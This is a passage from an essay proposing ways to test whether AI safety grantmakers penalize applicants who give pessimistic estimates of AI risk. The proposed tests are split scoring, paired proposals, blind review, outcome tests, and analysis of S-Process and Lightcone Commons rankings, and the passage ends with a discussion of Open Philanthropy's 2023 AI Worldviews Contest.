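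For most research applications due from late January 2025, NIH reviewers give one score for importance, which combines significance and innovation, and one for rigor and feasibility. They no longer score the investigators and their environment, but only judge whether these are adequate for the project. NIH hoped the change would reduce the influence of applicants' reputations.

An AI safety funder with several evaluators could adapt the idea by having each answer six questions before discussing an application or choosing an overall score.

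| Question for the evaluator | Reason for refusal it would detect |
|---|---|
| How sound, original and productive is the work, whatever its importance? | Doubts about quality |
| If the work succeeded, how much would it reduce the risk if present methods can be made safe, and if they can't? | Doubts about relevance |
| How likely is each of those cases? | A different forecast of AI |
| How much of the work could you inspect? | Secrecy |
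| How much more money could the applicant use well? | Enough money already |
| Did the applicant's own estimate of the risk change your opinion, and in which direction? | A reaction to the estimate |

If doubts about quality explain the refusals, the refused pessimists should have low quality scores, but if the funder penalizes alarm, they should have good scores on everything except the overall rating. For example, suppose an overall score usually falls within a point of the average of quality and relevance. If a pessimistic group scored 8 on both but only 5 overall, those two scores wouldn't explain the three-point shortfall. Frequent shortfalls like this among pessimistic groups, but not among similar moderate groups, would be good reason to suspect a penalty. If pessimistic groups' overall scores were consistently higher than their other scores predicted, that would suggest the funder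 rewards alarm.

The method fails if the evaluator's reaction to the applicant's risk estimate has already affected the separate scores. Erosheva and colleagues (2020) found that differences in criterion scores fully accounted for why Black applicants to NIH received worse preliminary overall scores than white applicants, so reviewers did not seem to disadvantage Black applicants when combining the criteria. That result does not show whether the criterion scores were fair. Similarly, an AI safety funder could find that low quality scores explained every rejection of a pessimistic applicant, even if annoyance at a 90 percent risk estimate had lowered those scores.

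Having different people judge research quality and risk level would help. Open Philanthropy made a similar split in 2016, when it asked outside reviewers about the quality of MIRI's papers and had its own advisors judge their relevance. Outside reviewers who judge only quality would not need to see the applicant's risk estimate.

### The same proposal with a different risk estimate

In a paired test, the funder would prepare two versions of each proposal, identical except that the applicant's leader puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent in one and 90 percent in the other. It would then assign the versions to evaluators at random, with no evaluator seeing both versions of the same proposal.

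If evaluators care only about quality, relevance and openness, they should approve both versions equally often. If they penalize alarm, they would approve the 90 percent version less often, and if they reward it, more often. The difference would also reflect any conclusions they drew about the leader's competence. To test for this, the funder could add a third version in which the leader explains how they reached 90 percent. If evaluators penalized this version less, they had probably been treating the unexplained figure as a sign of poor judgment.

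The test needs many reviews. Suppose evaluators approve 30 percent of the 10 percent versions and 20 percent of the 90 percent versions. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 0.05 threshold, the funder needs about this many reviews of each version:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.30 − 0.20)² ≈ 290

That makes 580 reviews, or about 48 each for a panel of twelve. If the true difference were only five points, 30 percent against 25, the funder would need about 1,250 reviews of each version. Fewer reviews would be needed if evaluators gave scores instead of a yes or no. If the scores follow a bell curve, the ten-point difference in approvals corresponds to a drop of about 0.32 standard deviations, which the funder could detect with about 156 reviews of each version. Some evaluators probably react to alarm much more than others, so results from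 a panel of twelve would mostly apply to those twelve people.

Forscher and colleagues (2019) took 48 real R01 grant proposals, changed the investigators' names to suggest a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman, and had 412 scientists review three proposals each. They found little or no race or gender bias in these initial reviews. The experiment shows that researchers can test real proposals this way, but AI safety has far fewer than 412 experienced grant evaluators.

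A funder would also have to use little-known or invented applicants, because evaluators wouldn't believe a proposal from MIRI that gave a 10 percent estimate. Some proposals wouldn't make sense in both versions. For example, evaluators might mark down a plan to campaign for a worldwide halt as inconsistent if the applicant thinks catastrophe is unlikely. Evaluators who agreed to the experiment could guess its purpose, but secretly sending them fake applications would waste their time and damage trust.

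The funder could vary secrecy in the same experiment by including a promise to publish results in half of the proposals and an offer to show them only in confidence in the other half. The four approval rates would estimate f(p, s), the chance of a grant for each combination of outlook and secrecy in the earlier formulas. Detecting whether evaluators forgive secrecy in moderates but not in pessimists would take about four times as many reviews as detecting an overall difference of the same size. The experiment would measure the direct effect of pessimism but not its total effect, because nobody can randomly assign beliefs to organizations to estimate how often pessimism makes them secretive.

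### Hiding the organization's identity

Evaluators could also read proposals without names, biographies or statements about the probability of catastrophe. An organization's scores should then rise if its reputation for alarm had been costing it money, and fall if the reputation had been helping.

Nakamura and colleagues (2021) tested blind review at NIH by having reviewers read 1,200 past applications in either original or redacted form. Redaction narrowed the gap between Black and white applicants, mainly because white applicants scored slightly worse when their identities were hidden. Blind review in AI safety might likewise narrow a gap between moderates and pessimists by removing the advantage of well-known moderate groups, without raising pessimists' scores.

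Redaction can't hide an unusual agenda. Few groups work on embedded agency, so reviewers may recognize the applicant, and they can tell from a proposal for a treaty against superintelligence what its writers think of the danger. A funder could ask reviewers to guess the applicant and analyze only the cases where they guessed wrong, but those would tend to be the least distinctive proposals.

Hiding an organization's identity from reviewers also hides its track record, which is legitimate evidence of quality, so a good group might score worse only because reviewers could not see what it had achieved. A change in scores also would not show which part of the organization's identity mattered, since its name reminds reviewers of its community ties, manners and past disputes as well. Hiding identities works better for finished papers, which reviewers can judge without knowing who wrote them.

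### Whether applicants just above the line do better

The economist Gary Becker proposed a test for discrimination that uses results instead of decisions. If a bank requires Black borrowers to be safer than white borrowers before it will lend to them, the Black borrowers who barely qualify should default less often than the white borrowers who barely qualify. Applied to grants, the test compares how pessimistic and moderate groups that narrowly won funding later performed. If the pessimistic groups did better, they probably faced a higher bar, and if they did worse, they probably faced a lower one.

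The test has to compare groups close to the funding cutoff, because average success rates depend heavily on how many applicants were far above it. In the example below, the funder requires at least a 50 percent chance of success from moderate groups but 60 percent from pessimistic ones.

| Funded groups | With a 90% chance of success | Just above the bar | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderates | 20 | 20, at 50% | 70% |
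| Pessimists | 5 | 15, at 60% | 67.5% |

The penalty against pessimists shows up in the groups just above the bar. The averages would wrongly suggest that the funder had been lenient with pessimists, because the funded ones do slightly worse on average. Outsiders can't identify the groups just above the bar from a grant database, but a funder can if it kept its evaluators' scores or votes. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made hundreds of small grants, may have had the most cases to compare.

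Success is much harder to measure in AI safety than in lending because nobody can observe how much a grant reduced the chance of a catastrophe. Papers and citations are easier to count, but they favor open groups in established fields. A secretive group could do excellent work and still appear to fail, which would hide a penalty against such groups in grant decisions. Judging each grantee by conditions set in advance, as Open Philanthropy did for MIRI's renewal, would be an improvement, though the funder would still be the judge.

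A funder can also seem to penalize pessimism when the analyst's measure of success omits something the funder values. Suppose a funder ignores risk estimates, adds its scores for quality and relevance, and funds any proposal that totals 12 or more. A group that scores 4 for relevance needs 8 for quality, while one that scores 8 for relevance needs only 4. If pessimistic groups tend to choose agendas that the funder considers irrelevant, those that barely qualify will on average be better researchers than the moderate groups that barely qualify. An analyst who measured success only by the quality of their papers would wrongly conclude that the funder penalized alarm. Even if pessimistic groups did face a higher bar, that wouldn't show whether the funder disliked alarm or sincerely underestimated these groups.

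### Disagreement among evaluators in the S-Process

The S-Process curves show how much good each evaluator expects from an applicant's next dollar, so they already record something close to separate opinions. A curve normally falls as the applicant receives more money. The software then takes the evaluators in turn, assigning money from each according to that evaluator's own priorities (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

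Ana and Ben are invented evaluators who can each allocate $200,000 between Northlight, the group of alarmed mathematicians, and Fernbank, a moderate laboratory. The table gives the value each places on successive payments of $100,000.

| Payment | Ana: Northlight | Ana: Fernbank | Ben: Northlight | Ben: Fernbank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Second | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Third | 4 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
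| Fourth | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to Northlight. Ben gives his first $100,000 to Fernbank. On her second turn, Ana values a second payment to Northlight at 5 and a second payment to Fernbank at 3, so she chooses Northlight again. Ben chooses Fernbank again, and each group gets $200,000. An evaluator who held the average of their opinions would value the first payment to Northlight at 3 and the fourth payment to Fernbank at 3.5, and so would give all $400,000 to Fernbank.

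In a real round, evaluators don't have equal budgets, because Tallinn, the donor, defers to some more than to others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected the freedom track's evaluators to recommend $2–4 million in 2025, but they recommended $13.99 million. It expected the same of the fairness track's evaluators, who recommended $1.8 million. A pessimistic group's grant therefore depends partly on how much Tallinn trusts the evaluators who like it.

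The curves could distinguish explanations that look identical in a list of grants. Two evaluators might both recommend a small grant, one because they think the group is good but nearly has enough money, the other because they have a low opinion of it. The first would value the group's first $50,000 very highly and the rest hardly at all, while the second would give it a low value throughout. Comparing curves from evaluators with different forecasts of AI would also help. If those who expect present methods to fail valued Northlight highly and the others didn't, regardless of their views on its director's estimate, the likely reason would be the relevance of its work.

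The fund publishes only the resulting amounts, but evaluators may publish their own curves, including those from before and after discussion, if they protect the privacy of applicants and anonymous colleagues. The earlier ones would be especially useful because the evaluators had influenced one another less at that point.

In the public table, the average evaluator recommended nothing for MIRI but $40,000 across two projects of the Agent Foundations Field Network, whose name refers to the kind of theory MIRI used to pursue. This is only weak evidence that the subject alone did not discourage the panel, because MIRI had moved on to other work.

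The people who award Speculation Grants decide before the panel does, so their awards reflect a partly separate opinion. In 2025, seven recipients had already received more from these grants than the panel later recommended. The Center for AI Safety, for example, received a Speculation Grant of $433,911, and the panel recommended $289,000. An analyst could check whether the panel was more likely to recommend less than the earlier grant when the recipient was pessimistic, though seven cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

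Evaluators still have to combine everything they care about into one number per dollar. Mowshowitz, who has been an evaluator four times, wrote in 2026 that he didn't know how to form a single ranking from many conflicting considerations. He also reported more than 200 applications in that year's round. The fund expects evaluators to spend 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application, so they rely heavily on what they already think of an organization. A low curve doesn't show whether the evaluator doubted the research, thought the agenda irrelevant or disliked the applicant's public statements. Adding the separate questions to the software would address this, but it would also add work for people who are already short of time.

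### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons, Habryka's platform, uses a version of the same process for many funders at once. It planned to announce its first recommendations around 22 October 2026. According to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, the grants had been settled and a report on them published by mid-November.

A list of recipients has the usual limits of a grant database, and cost sharing between funders adds another. Funders who want to support the same project pay in proportion to how much they are giving in the round. If one is giving $3 million and another $1 million, and both want a group to receive $100,000, the first pays $75,000 and the second $25,000. The second funder might still be the more enthusiastic one, so an analyst needs each funder's ranking of the applicants to compare their opinions.

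By default, everyone on the platform can see evaluators' rankings. Habryka encourages evaluators to write down what they look for in a team and what they predict about the future, and these notes would help separate relevance from quality. Evaluators revise their rankings every few months, so an analyst could see whether an organization lost support after publishing weak work or after a bleak public statement. Several funders and evaluators consider the same application at the same time, so their disagreements can't come from differences in when or to whom the organization applied.

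Evaluators don't have to explain their rankings. They may also ignore applications outside their expertise, so a group's absence from a ranking doesn't mean the evaluator rejected it. Habryka selects most of the evaluators, although funders can bring their own. He has argued for years that other funders are too cautious about controversial organizations, so his choices could favor such groups. Evaluators also earn 2 percent of the money that funders direct through them, which gives them a reason to rank applicants in ways funders will like. An evaluator could then rank a group low because funders dislike its alarm about AI risk, and the ranking could be mistaken for doubt about its research.

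### The 2023 AI Worldviews Contest

In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays on how likely AGI was to arrive by 2043, or on how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control would be if AGI arrived by 2070. The contest comes closer to a direct test than most grants do, because judges at a major funder chose among arguments about the level of risk itself.

All six winning essays pointed toward less danger or a later arrival than the most pessimistic organizations expect.

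| Prize | Essay and authors | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| First, $50,000 | *AGI and the EMH*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish | People who expected either explosive growth or extinction would save less, which would raise interest rates. Rates were low, so markets did not expect AGI soon. |
| First, $50,000 | *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope | Human evolution gives no reason to expect AI's abilities to leap suddenly beyond its developers' control, as Soares had warned. |
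| Second, $37,500 | *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, David Wheaton | Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals. |
| Second, $37,500 | *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff | Broadly comparable cases from history suggest a starting estimate far below MIRI's. |
| Third, $25,000 | *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen | AI trained only to imitate people is probably not an existential threat. |
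| Third, $25,000 | *"Dissolving" AI Risk*, Alex Bates | Once forecasters account for their uncertainty, the risk is probably low, although a few very dangerous possibilities raise the average. |

A penalty for alarm would predict this result, but so would other explanations. The judges may have found these arguments the strongest. The entries may also have leaned the same way, perhaps because committed pessimists had less interest in writing for the contest when MIRI's arguments were already widely available. If the judges were indifferent to direction and half of the entries argued for lower risk or a later arrival, the chance that all six winners would do so is about 1.6 percent. If 80 percent of the entries did, the chance is about 26 percent.

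The judging criteria could also have favored skeptics of high risk even if the judges had nothing against alarming conclusions. Open Philanthropy assessed how much an essay would inform the judges' thinking, whether by changing their central estimate, changing how they spread their probabilities around it, or clarifying what research would be useful. Judges who already knew the main arguments for catastrophe would learn little from hearing them again. An essay could also win without persuading anyone of its conclusion. Cohen's essay, for instance, concerned one way of building AI. He and two colleagues had argued in 2022 that a different kind of advanced agent would probably have catastrophic consequences, so he hardly won for being unconcerned about AI risk.

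The contest also can't separate judgments of quality from judgments of risk level, because the essays were about the risk level. A judge who thought catastrophe unlikely might have rated Wheaton's reasoning more highly for that reason, as the experiments on prior belief would suggest, but might also have had good grounds for both opinions. The judges were also choosing essays rather than grants, so someone who gave Pope a prize for criticizing Soares's argument could still have recommended a grant to MIRI.

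A future contest could test this better if each judge recorded their probabilities before reading any essays and again after each one. If judges gave high marks to skeptical essays that hadn't changed their estimates, but gave high marks to pessimistic essays only when those essays had changed their estimates, they would be holding the pessimistic essays to a higher standard. Open Philanthropy could also have asked outside readers to rate the arguments in a sample of the losing essays without telling them which essays had won.
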